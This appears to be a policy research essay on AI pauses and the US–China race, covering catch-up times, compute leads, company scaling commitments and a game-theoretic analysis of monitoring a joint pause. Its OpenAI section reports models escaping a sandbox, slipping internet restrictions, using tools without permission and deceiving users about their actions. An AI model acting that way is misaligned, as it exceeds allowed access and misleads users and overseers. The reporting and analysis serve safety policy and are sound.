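Gan shows that a developer can keep both promises at a productivity of 0.69. The developer studies safety with all its compute for a year, then replays the original takeoff with all spare compute still going to safety. The hazard reaches the cap just as the takeoff ends, and the overall risk of catastrophe is 8%. It isn't known whether any policy would succeed at a productivity between 0.57 and 0.69. These limits mean that a month of ordinary safety research must remove at least 4.8% of all later hazard for success to be possible, and that 5.8% is enough.

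These are surprisingly close together, so the theory leaves little doubt about what the regulator needs to know, but nobody knows it. The 8.3% comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict regulation would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, which Gan interprets as the effect of a year's pause. A guess like this could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and half of 8.3% would not be enough.

The minimum productivity depends less on the length of the lead than on how dangerous AI is to begin with. With the same cap, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months and lowers the minimum from 0.57 to about 0.52. If China could catch up in six months, the minimum would rise to about 0.72. If instead the risk at full speed were 25% rather than 75%, with the cap unchanged, the final model would be only about 12 times too dangerous and the minimum would fall to about 0.35. A year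 is therefore more likely to be enough by the estimates of people who were already less worried about AI.

The same kind of risk ceiling that raised the global risk to 97% can be part of a promising plan if the leader pauses early. In the 97% simulation, the leader obeyed the ceiling by racing until its models became too dangerous and then slowing down. A leader that studies safety first and then replays the takeoff obeys it by waiting at the start, when a follower has much less to copy. It also restarts with 12.5% of its compute on capability research, far above the 0.86% it needs to stay ahead. A company facing only a ceiling would probably race first, because that brings better products sooner, so a regulator worried about a foreign rival would also have to require the early pause.

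## Whether a lost lead can be won back

A leader that waits longer than its rival needs to catch up loses its lead, but may be able to regain it. Opponents of restraint often talk as though a lost lead can't be regained. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

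### Models, compute and customers

The writer Dan Wang says in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that America has better models than China, about seven times as much compute, and AI companies that can earn far more. He says these companies use the money to hire many of the world's best engineers, including Chinese researchers who come for the pay and the chips.

A leader that pauses capability research mainly loses its advantage in models. Rivals can erase that advantage in months, but one successful training run can restore it. The compute lead changes more slowly because chip factories take years to build, so a leader that lost it would also need years to regain it. Some parts of the commercial lead are easier to win back than others. Customers can switch to a better model in an afternoon and switch back as easily, but an engineer who joins a competitor takes knowledge along and may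 never return.

Nobody knows exactly how large the American compute lead is. AI Futures Project's *why america wins* put the American share of advanced AI chips in 2024 at 75% and China's at 15%, or five to one. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria estimates that by October 2026 the United States had the equivalent of more than 30 million H100s, while China had about one million in Chinese-designed chips and could rent almost another million in Southeast Asia. Counting the chips China could rent, the ratio would be about fifteen to one.

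### Rebuilding a lead with compute

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues for Forethought that America can afford to slow its research because its real advantage is compute. He puts the national ratio at about nine to one. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. (This is roughly the square root of 3.5, so it agrees with the rule in Gan's model.)

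Suppose an American lab uses its whole model lead for safety and security, and is now level with a Chinese lab. If the Chinese lab puts all its compute into capability research, the American lab can keep pace with 29% of its own compute. With 57%, it would have twice its rival's research compute and progress about 1.4 times as fast, and it could use the other 43% for safety.

At the full 1.9 times, and with no copying, the American lab would regain a six-month lead after about 13 months. But if copying let the rival close 13.3% of the gap each month, as in the earlier catch-up example, the lead would level off at about three and a half months. At half that rate of copying, it would level off at about seven months.

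Parrack's estimate of the labs' compute may be too cautious. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a calculation by IFP, a think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Under the square-root rule, the American labs' research would be four times as fast, and the rebuilt lead would level off at about five and a half months despite the copying. IFP thinks this much compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets China close half of that lead.

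Parrack also argues that extra compute would give the United States an advantage even if it did not restore the model lead. With equally capable models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and one American lab matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else, or 15 times as much if three American labs each matched it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that China can train a few competitive models, but that its limited compute restricts how widely it can deploy them.

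This comparison works only while the models are about equally good. If China's models could find software flaws that American ones couldn't, American defenders might all miss the same flaw, even if there were nine times as many of them.

### How the compute argument could fail

Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals, and that China already has enough chips to match the scale of a leading American training run. Pooling would make the American advantage much smaller. If the United States had nine times China's compute and the largest American lab held a fifth of it, that lab would have 1.8 times as much compute as all of China, and its research would be only about 1.3 times as fast. But CSIS expects a single frontier model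 to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. China would have to put most of its present stock into one project, leaving little for customers.

A second danger is that export controls fail. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that they will largely fail if America relies on them alone, partly because of smuggling. Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that the controls have pushed Chinese companies to build their own chips, and that Huawei has gained most. Castro may be right in the long run, but the controls still seem to hurt Chinese AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that one of them, Zhipu, has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

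*The Lithography Lever* reports that China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines, which print the fine patterns on chips, in each of 2024 and 2025. At that rate, China could approach or reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. A one-year pause is short compared with a decade, but a ten-year pause could outlast the US advantage that is supposed to make it safe.

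Parrack's argument also depends on America continuing to build data centres. Forethought's earlier suggestion of limiting chips first, to avoid a compute overhang, would remove the advantage that Parrack relies on, unless China limited its chips too. An American government acting alone therefore has to choose between a smaller overhang and a better chance of recovering its lead.

The remaining objection is that America might accidentally slow too much and let China pull ahead. *If US AI slows down* concludes that limits on research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because Chinese labs would have less to copy. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares those labs to a water-skier who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison is exaggerated because China does plenty of its own research, but a lab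 that takes the lead does lose the advantage of having a leader to copy.

The United States could also copy China. That would be easy while the best Chinese models are open-weight, though Chinese companies now seem to be keeping more of their best work private.

### Overtaken and still first

Gan simulates what happens when a leader pauses for 36 months at the start of takeoff and its rival ignores the pause. The follower catches up at month 12. The leader restarts at month 36 and still completes the takeoff first, at month 39.6. At the same capability and date, the follower's research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. Under Gan's equations, the follower would finish on its own at about month 48.

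The result depends mostly on that 13%. To be 7.6 times as fast through compute alone, the leader would need about 58 times as much compute, far more than any estimate here. The table shows what the same equations give for smaller advantages, assuming the leader starts six months ahead and both sides' compute doubles every six months.

| Leader's compute advantage | Leader's research speed | Follower draws level | Follower finishes alone | Longest pause that still lets the leader finish first |
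|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58× (needed for Gan's result) | 7.6× | month 12 | month 48 | 46 months |
| 16× (ChinaTalk) | 4× | month 11 | month 38 | 35 months |
| 3.5× (Parrack) | 1.9× | month 8 | month 28 | 20 months |

With Parrack's figure, the follower would finish eight months before the leader ended a 36-month pause, so Gan's reassuring result doesn't apply to a pause that long. With the same figure, a leader that paused for 18 months would fall behind at month 8 but still finish first. In every row, the leader can wait at least twice as long as its rival needs to catch up. These calculations are rough, and they leave out the possibility of the leader copying its rival, which would help the leader.

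In Gan's simulation, however, the follower has the best models from month 12 until about month 38. If the follower can use them to do something permanent in that time, it won't matter much who completes the takeoff first. Gan accepts this and notes that a temporary lead is decisive only if it is valuable in itself.

### What a rival could do with a short lead

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two futures. In the first, American policymakers tighten chip controls, disrupt distillation and speed up AI adoption. Democracies gain a lead of 12 to 24 months and set the rules for the technology. In the second, policymakers leave the loopholes open, and Chinese companies catch up with American ones or overtake them. Authoritarian governments then shape the rules, and the best models make repression easier because it needs fewer human enforcers.

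Anthropic has evidence for some of the steps. China's military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks, and it helped Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built a model like this first, the Chinese government could have exploited such flaws before American defenders knew about them. Patching the flaws later wouldn't recover any secrets already stolen.

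The claim that an AI lead would become lasting dominance is mostly assumption. Anthropic asserts that a government could put a new AI capability into the field in weeks, and that a lead in AI would bring a widening lead in chips, biotechnology and materials. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that somebody still has to source the minerals, build the drones and train the units that use them. Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capability gap would let one side defeat the other, and for how long.

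Anthropic says that the competition has no finish line. If so, a country that falls behind can catch up, unless the lead helps its rival pull further ahead. Anthropic argues that it would, because compute lets researchers find better methods, and better models then help to build their successors. But this process starts with compute, which a pause in research needn't reduce. In the second scenario, America loses ground because it fails to control chips and distillation, not because it slows down. The scenarios therefore support chip controls more than they count against restraint.

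The claim about rules is also doubtful. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by spreading cheap AI worldwide, so influence over rules might depend more on having customers than on having the most advanced models. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, points out that people downloaded the Chinese open model Qwen three billion times in six months, and China gained those users while America was still racing.

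Leavy thinks a country can win either by supplying the open model that everyone builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's September plan threatens both. The complaint about open models has some force, because the plan would require recalling a model if something went wrong, and nobody can recall an open model after release. But it is a complaint about the plan's rules and would apply at any speed of development. On superintelligence, Leavy assumes that whoever builds it first can control it and keep everyone else from catching up.

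Few people have tried to estimate how likely an early lead is to become permanent. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, published by Forethought in October, estimates this for a country that uses AI and robots to industrialise space first. It considers whether that country could destroy rivals' rockets at launch, using interceptors that would cost $150 billion to $390 billion to set up. It gives an 85% chance that the first mover gains a large but recoverable lead and a 5% chance that it gains a decisive one, meaning complete domination without effective opposition. These are judgements about space, so they are of little use for judging a lead in cyberweapons or drones. Still, a 5% chance of permanent loss is too high to ignore.

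Trying to keep a lead carries its own risk. Bauschard cites a warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan before their advantage became durable. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. If no lead is ever large enough to allow a slowdown, a policy of getting ahead first rules out unilateral restraint.

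### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI provides a recent test of whether a company can win back a lost lead. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The pause lasted two weeks, according to *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026). OpenAI then launched GPT-6 Astra in early September (*Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro*, Expansión, 2026).

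OpenAI paused training again later that month, after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written digest of a report in *The Verge*, says the pause began on 20 September and also covered evaluation and tool use. Training was still on hold on 29 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, so this second pause lasted at least nine days. Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* reports that OpenAI asked roughly 25% of its production engineers to focus on safety.

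OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that the model used outside tools without permission and deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor had. OpenAI kept the base model for further training, so it lost a product launch but not all the work behind it.

In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware places OpenAI between them, along with Google and Meta. OpenAI was still ahead of the Chinese labs after two pauses and a cancelled release.

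OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence that a lost lead can be won back. They were short, and OpenAI had a new model on sale between them. An index of released models also provides little information about what a company is training, and nobody knows where OpenAI would have ranked without the interruptions. It may have lost ground to Anthropic, which launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day the cancellation became public. At most, the episode shows that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without falling out of the leading group.

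Parrack argues that OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs and forced pauses because it rushed, and that working more steadily might have taken no longer. Some restraint would then cause no delay, but only if going slower would have prevented the failures.

### From lost sales to lost chips

A company that falls behind for longer could lose customers, leaving it with less money for chips and engineers, which would make its next model worse and drive away more customers. China's labs show how hard it is to compete from that position. The country's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

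A modest loss of revenue shouldn't start the spiral by itself. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic may give up 5–7% of its revenue to block distillation. If a company whose stock of chips would otherwise have quadrupled in a year cuts its purchases by 7%, it ends the year with about 5% fewer chips, and by the square-root rule its research is less than 3% slower. To lose a quarter of its research speed, it would have to cut purchases by 58%. That could happen if investors lost confidence, because they pay for data centres in the expectation of future sales.

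Slowing capability research can also leave a company with more to sell. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving compute from capability research to serving customers and safety research. In their example, capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay takeoff by about a year.

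If every American company did this, none would lose customers to a faster domestic competitor. *If US AI slows down* doubts that the revenue they did lose would simply go to Chinese labs. A company that did this alone would have 2.7 times as much compute for customers, but would be selling an ageing model. Its revenue might rise for a few months, then fall as competitors released better models. It would have to resume faster research before the drop in revenue greatly reduced its chip purchases.

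## How the power to enforce restraint wears away

A leader that loses its lead may be able to regain it, but until then it has less power to make others hold back. This matters most once developers or governments have agreed to pause together. A *breakout* happens when one of them resumes capability research, secretly or openly, and the *response window* is the time the others have to respond before the breakout succeeds. A country that is a year ahead can take months to notice that its rival is cheating and still restart its own research in time, but a country that is level with its rival has hardly any time to respond.

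A lead also helps bring about an agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) suggests that China might sign a treaty because it shares many American fears about AI, and because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. If the United States slowed down first and China caught up, China would no longer need a treaty to get that tie. If Amodei is right, leading companies also have more influence over their competitors' standards.

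### What companies promise if a rival goes ahead

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now argues some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace".

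For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends much more for the industry than it commits to doing alone. It thinks every frontier developer with such a model should make a strong case that even a leading state couldn't steal it and cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, which might or might not achieve that. It has also promised to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

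This is less of a reversal than it looks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's personal views, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if its competitors didn't adopt similar ones. But the company has become much more open about expecting to need that right. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

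OpenAI starts with stricter rules and allows itself to relax them. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars it from releasing a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and requires safeguards even during development for a model with "Critical" capability. OpenAI adds in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

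Each clause is reasonable by itself, but together they give the least careful serious competitor a good deal of influence over everyone else. Applying them also requires knowing what competitors are doing. OpenAI's clause is triggered by a release, which is public. Anthropic has to be confident about conduct that mostly happens inside other companies, which it has no right to inspect. If every company promised to hold back only when it was confident that the others would, they could all hold back or all race without breaking their promises.

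### An agreement between two rivals

Governments can inspect and spy on each other, so they have a better chance of making such promises work. Gan examines when two countries would keep an agreement to pause. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month pause by both leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, hardly better than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. But a leader pausing alone has to stop after 12 months or lose its lead. Two countries pausing together can go on, and the risk falls to 7% after two years and 2.3% after three. (These figures assume that whoever finishes its takeoff first can end the danger from the other. If not, a two-year pause leaves a 79% risk.)

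Both countries gain from the pause, but each could gain more by cheating. Gan assigns values to the possible outcomes. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the technology is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one gets away with a breakout. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing the technology subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

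| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets a higher payoff by advancing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). Without monitoring, both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

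Monitoring can change this if a country that catches a cheat is willing to respond. In Gan's example it is, because racing is worth 1.0 and continuing to wait is worth only 0.6. The cheat then also gets 1.0. Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring produces while a breakout is under way, and w the response window in months. Inspectors catch the cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay if

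(1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5.

This requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. A shorter window therefore needs more frequent findings.

Each country must also lose no more from monitoring than it gains by pausing instead of racing. In the example, it loses 27m and gains 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, which is one finding every 18 months. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months.

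With a 12-month window, the cheapest monitoring that makes cheating unattractive on average has only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, so a breakout would still succeed about two times in three. Even if the countries spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring, that chance would stay below half. A government that believed a breakout could end in its permanent defeat would probably want better odds. It would also have to trust its rival to understand the calculation, because racing remains an equilibrium of the game, and both countries will cheat if each expects the other to.

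### How the window shrinks

When the pause begins, the follower in Gan's model needs 12 months to catch up. During the pause, neither country's models improve and the gap between them stays the same. But both countries keep adding chips, so after a year a follower that breaks out of the pause can do its own research twice as fast and needs only 8.6 months to catch up.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring | Agreement possible? |
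|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but at month 24 it would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, compared with 1.0 from racing, so both would rather abandon the agreement.

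Comparing the two countries' best models would not reveal any problem with the agreement, because the gap between them would not have changed. A fixed inspection standard would also fail unnoticed, because inspectors who take ten months to find a breakout are fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later. Negotiators could address this by including a standard that tightens over time or by scheduling an earlier restart.

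### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never possible |
| The injured country needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| The injured country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
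| Follower has as much compute as the leader | never possible |
| Countries equal in compute and capability, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Leader would win 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |

Safety research helps because it makes cooperation more valuable without making cheating more attractive. If the agreement obliges the follower to match the leader's safety work, the risk during a three-year pause falls by about a third. Each country then has more to lose by breaking out, and the agreement survives with a window of 5.4 months instead of 6.9. This improvement looks unusually easy to make, particularly if the inspectors who check the pause can also check the safety programme.

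Similar rivals have more trouble keeping an agreement. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the window is only 4.4 months at the start. No agreement could then start at the original monitoring cost, but one could at half that cost. If the two countries are also equally capable, either one would move ahead on the first day of its own breakout. An agreement then works only if a country needs a lead of more than six months before it can do anything decisive.

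A stronger leader can make agreement harder. If the leader expects to win more of a race, its rival has less to gain from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. The agreement fails after 2.9 months when control is split 60–40 in the leader's favour, but lasts 25.7 months when the split is 45–55 in the follower's favour. A lead gives the leader time to respond, but the leader may have to share some of what it would have won for the agreement to last.

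The dates deserve little confidence because Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, which help determine all four payoffs. The game also treats each review of the agreement separately, although repeated dealings might make cooperation easier and false alarms might make it harder. It counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness it needs can threaten a country's security.

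The risks in the example are also milder than those in Gan's takeoff scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by joining the race, so its threat to restart is not believable and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, but the agreement fails at month 10.4. If the risk of a full-speed takeoff is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is believable immediately, but each side gains so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts about three days, or 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

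Gan also makes an even more important assumption, that a breakout succeeds once the follower passes the leader's frozen frontier. But when Gan simulated a leader that paused for 36 months while the follower ignored the pause, the follower passed the leader and still finished its takeoff second. If only finishing first matters, such a breakout isn't worth deterring. The shrinking window matters only if a country can use a temporary lead to do lasting harm, for instance by breaking into its rival's military networks.

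### Bargains when power is about to shift

Agreements can fail because of what the parties expect to happen later. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2006 that rivals may fight when one of them expects to lose power quickly, even though a peaceful settlement would leave both better off. The rising state can't commit to honouring today's terms once it is stronger.

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 100 each year for two years. The declining state would have an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only 20% next year, and whoever wins this year takes the prize in both years. If fighting costs the declining state 10, attacking now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10, or 150. To prevent the attack, the rising state can offer all 100 this year. It can also promise a generous share of next year's prize, but by then it could get 80 by threatening war, so the declining state can count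 on only about 20. The declining state therefore attacks, because the best offer it can believe is worth about 120, less than the 150 it expects from war.

Gan points out that his case differs from Powell's because the visible gap doesn't change during a pause. Both countries become better able to break out, but neither gains on the other. The cases are similar because growing power makes old promises hard to believe. If both governments can calculate that the agreement will fail in month 19, either might prefer to prepare its breakout in month 17. Gan doesn't model this, but if Powell's logic applies, an agreement could collapse well before its calculated end.

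Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed treaty, would add a shift of the kind Powell described. China would gain compute relative to the United States, and companies would have to publish their methods, which would remove most of the remaining American advantage. Forethought worries that if the treaty then collapsed, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race that followed. Forethought still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance. An American president might weigh those risks differently, especially late in the agreement, when the US would have the most to lose by staying in.

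### Plan A's five-year pause

In Plan A, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. The five-year pause is more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example.

The comparison is a little unfair, because compute in Plan A grows more slowly by then. Forethought quotes the plan's assumption that the stock of compute grows by roughly 1.3 to 2 times a year from 2034, whereas Gan assumes it quadruples each year. Near the middle of Plan A's range, compute doubles every 18 months. If the follower's lag and initial catch-up time stay the same, the agreement then lasts about 51 months under Gan's equations. But Plan A also makes the two countries more alike. If they are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive, the agreement lasts about 31 months at the same growth rate. Halving the cost of monitoring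 raises that to about 69 months, so the agreement could survive the full five years.

All of this assumes that a breakout takes months, but on Forethought's figures, the compute built up by 2033 would let a takeoff finish in about two weeks. Monitoring would then have to cost about one-fifteenth as much as in Gan's example. Also on those figures, the response window would shrink mostly before the pause begins, while the two countries are still building data centres. Plan A proposes making those data centres easy for a rival to destroy, which might deter a breakout that nobody could outrun.

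Monitoring might be that cheap in a declared data centre. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Under the system Astral Codex Ten describes, governments would trace existing chips through customer records and move them to licensed sites, where auditors from the other country would install monitoring equipment. More auditors would watch the chip factories. The equipment would take one or two years to get ready. A 1% surcharge seems encouraging, but it can't be matched to a row of Gan's table because his monitoring cost isn't in dollars.

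Forethought is less confident, because a cheating country could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the system. It suggests that the agreement should require AIs everywhere to refuse such work, but a government planning to break the agreement could presumably remove that restriction.

The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that a country using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to start a takeoff. That margin is comfortable for now, but it's harder to maintain as chips accumulate. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a Plan A co-author, notes that inspectors must then account for an ever larger share of the chips to rule out a secret project of a given size. For example, inspectors who had to rule out a project with 500,000 chips could lose track of 1% of a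 world stock of 50 million. If the stock grew a hundredfold, they could lose track of only 0.01%.

The same author puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the agreed ones at about 20%. A co-author puts the chance that the agreement will break down or seriously degrade within ten years at about 50%, or 29% over five years if the risk is spread evenly. Both numbers are personal judgements, but they suggest that Gan's game addresses the smaller danger. Governments can openly abandon an agreement when their leaders or interests change, however good the inspectors are. Astral Codex Ten cites as precedents the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted for decades before they collapsed over Ukraine, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years.

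### Consolidating and capping chips

In Gan's model, the response window shrinks because compute grows. If the number of chips stopped growing on the first day of the pause, then five years later the follower would still need 12 months to catch up. Limiting chips therefore gives the parties longer to enforce the pause while it lasts, and also prevents a rush when it ends. One contributor to Plan A, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, prefers a version that lets methods improve but heavily restricts the supply of chips, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

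The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI focuses on tracking the location of chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors might have to be able to reach any site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

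Consolidation would make monitoring cheaper, which in Gan's example can add a year or more to an agreement's life. It could also speed up the response. Each month that the injured country needs before it can restart makes Gan's agreement end about four months sooner. If a breakout has to happen at a known site, other governments could shut the site down instead of having to race against it. Scher and colleagues expect that knowing these governments could destroy the chips would deter some breakouts.

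Better security built into chips might eventually make it unnecessary to move them. Scher and colleagues think this security would take two to five years to develop, and perhaps another one or two to fit to existing chips. Until then, they see destroying the chips as the only alternative to gathering them together.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips may leave too little time to stop a breakout. If governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. In Gan's game, a ten-year window would need only a tenth as much monitoring as a 12-month one. Scher and colleagues chose the riskier option because people would otherwise lose the use of today's AI. Another argument for keeping the chips is security, since a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be insignificant beside legal projects with many millions,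 but could be one of the most powerful AI projects in the world if everybody else had given theirs up.

Even a strict cap would not keep restraint enforceable indefinitely. Better methods let a cheat do more with the same chips, which is why the draft treaty also restricts research. Countries outside the agreement would also catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China took part, and nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next closest developer would reach the current frontier within a couple of years.

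### Whether racing keeps the power to enforce

Gan's figures give some support to the argument for racing, which is that a leader that never slows down never lets its rival close in. The follower's catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months when both countries race at full speed, but it is 5.7 months two years into a shared pause.

But those 9.9 months are of little use unless the leader stops racing. The race in Gan's scenario lasts 18 months and carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and by the time it ends, it is too late to pause the takeoff. If the leader raced for a while first, it could propose an agreement from a position of strength, but there would be more chips in the world by then, because compute grows during a race as it does during a pause. The response window would probably also be shorter than if the leader had proposed the agreement earlier.

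Scher and colleagues give further reasons to expect a late agreement to be harder to enforce. More chips would be in more hands, and governments that had come to see AI as a military asset might have built secret data centres. Developers might have trained models that are dangerous to run. Inspectors would then have to control how people use existing models as well as how companies train new ones, which would be far more intrusive.

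The stronger argument against restraint is that a leader that slows down alone, before it has an agreement, could use up the catch-up time that would have made a joint pause enforceable. When the leader in Gan's model cuts capability research to 5% of its compute and its rival keeps going, the catch-up time falls to as low as 4.5 months. Under a monthly risk ceiling, it falls to 1.5 months. Both figures are well short of the 6.9 months that a joint pause needs at the original monitoring cost. A leader that wants a joint pause should therefore negotiate it first, or keep its own slowdown short and use the time to get inspectors and monitoring equipment ready.

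## Lives lost to delay and pauses that never end

Even if every country joined a pause and nobody broke it, people would keep dying of diseases that AI might have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. He thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field) could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, which would make most of these deaths avoidable.

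A one-year pause could cause fewer than a full year's deaths. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff delays the end of takeoff by only about five months, because the developer restarts with more chips. If the cures arrived at the end of takeoff, the pause would cause at most about 27 million deaths.

### The 97% test

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

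(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Hardly anyone faces this choice, since most people who want a pause want to launch later and more safely. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he did not mean to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. His main model is about when to launch.

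### How long to wait

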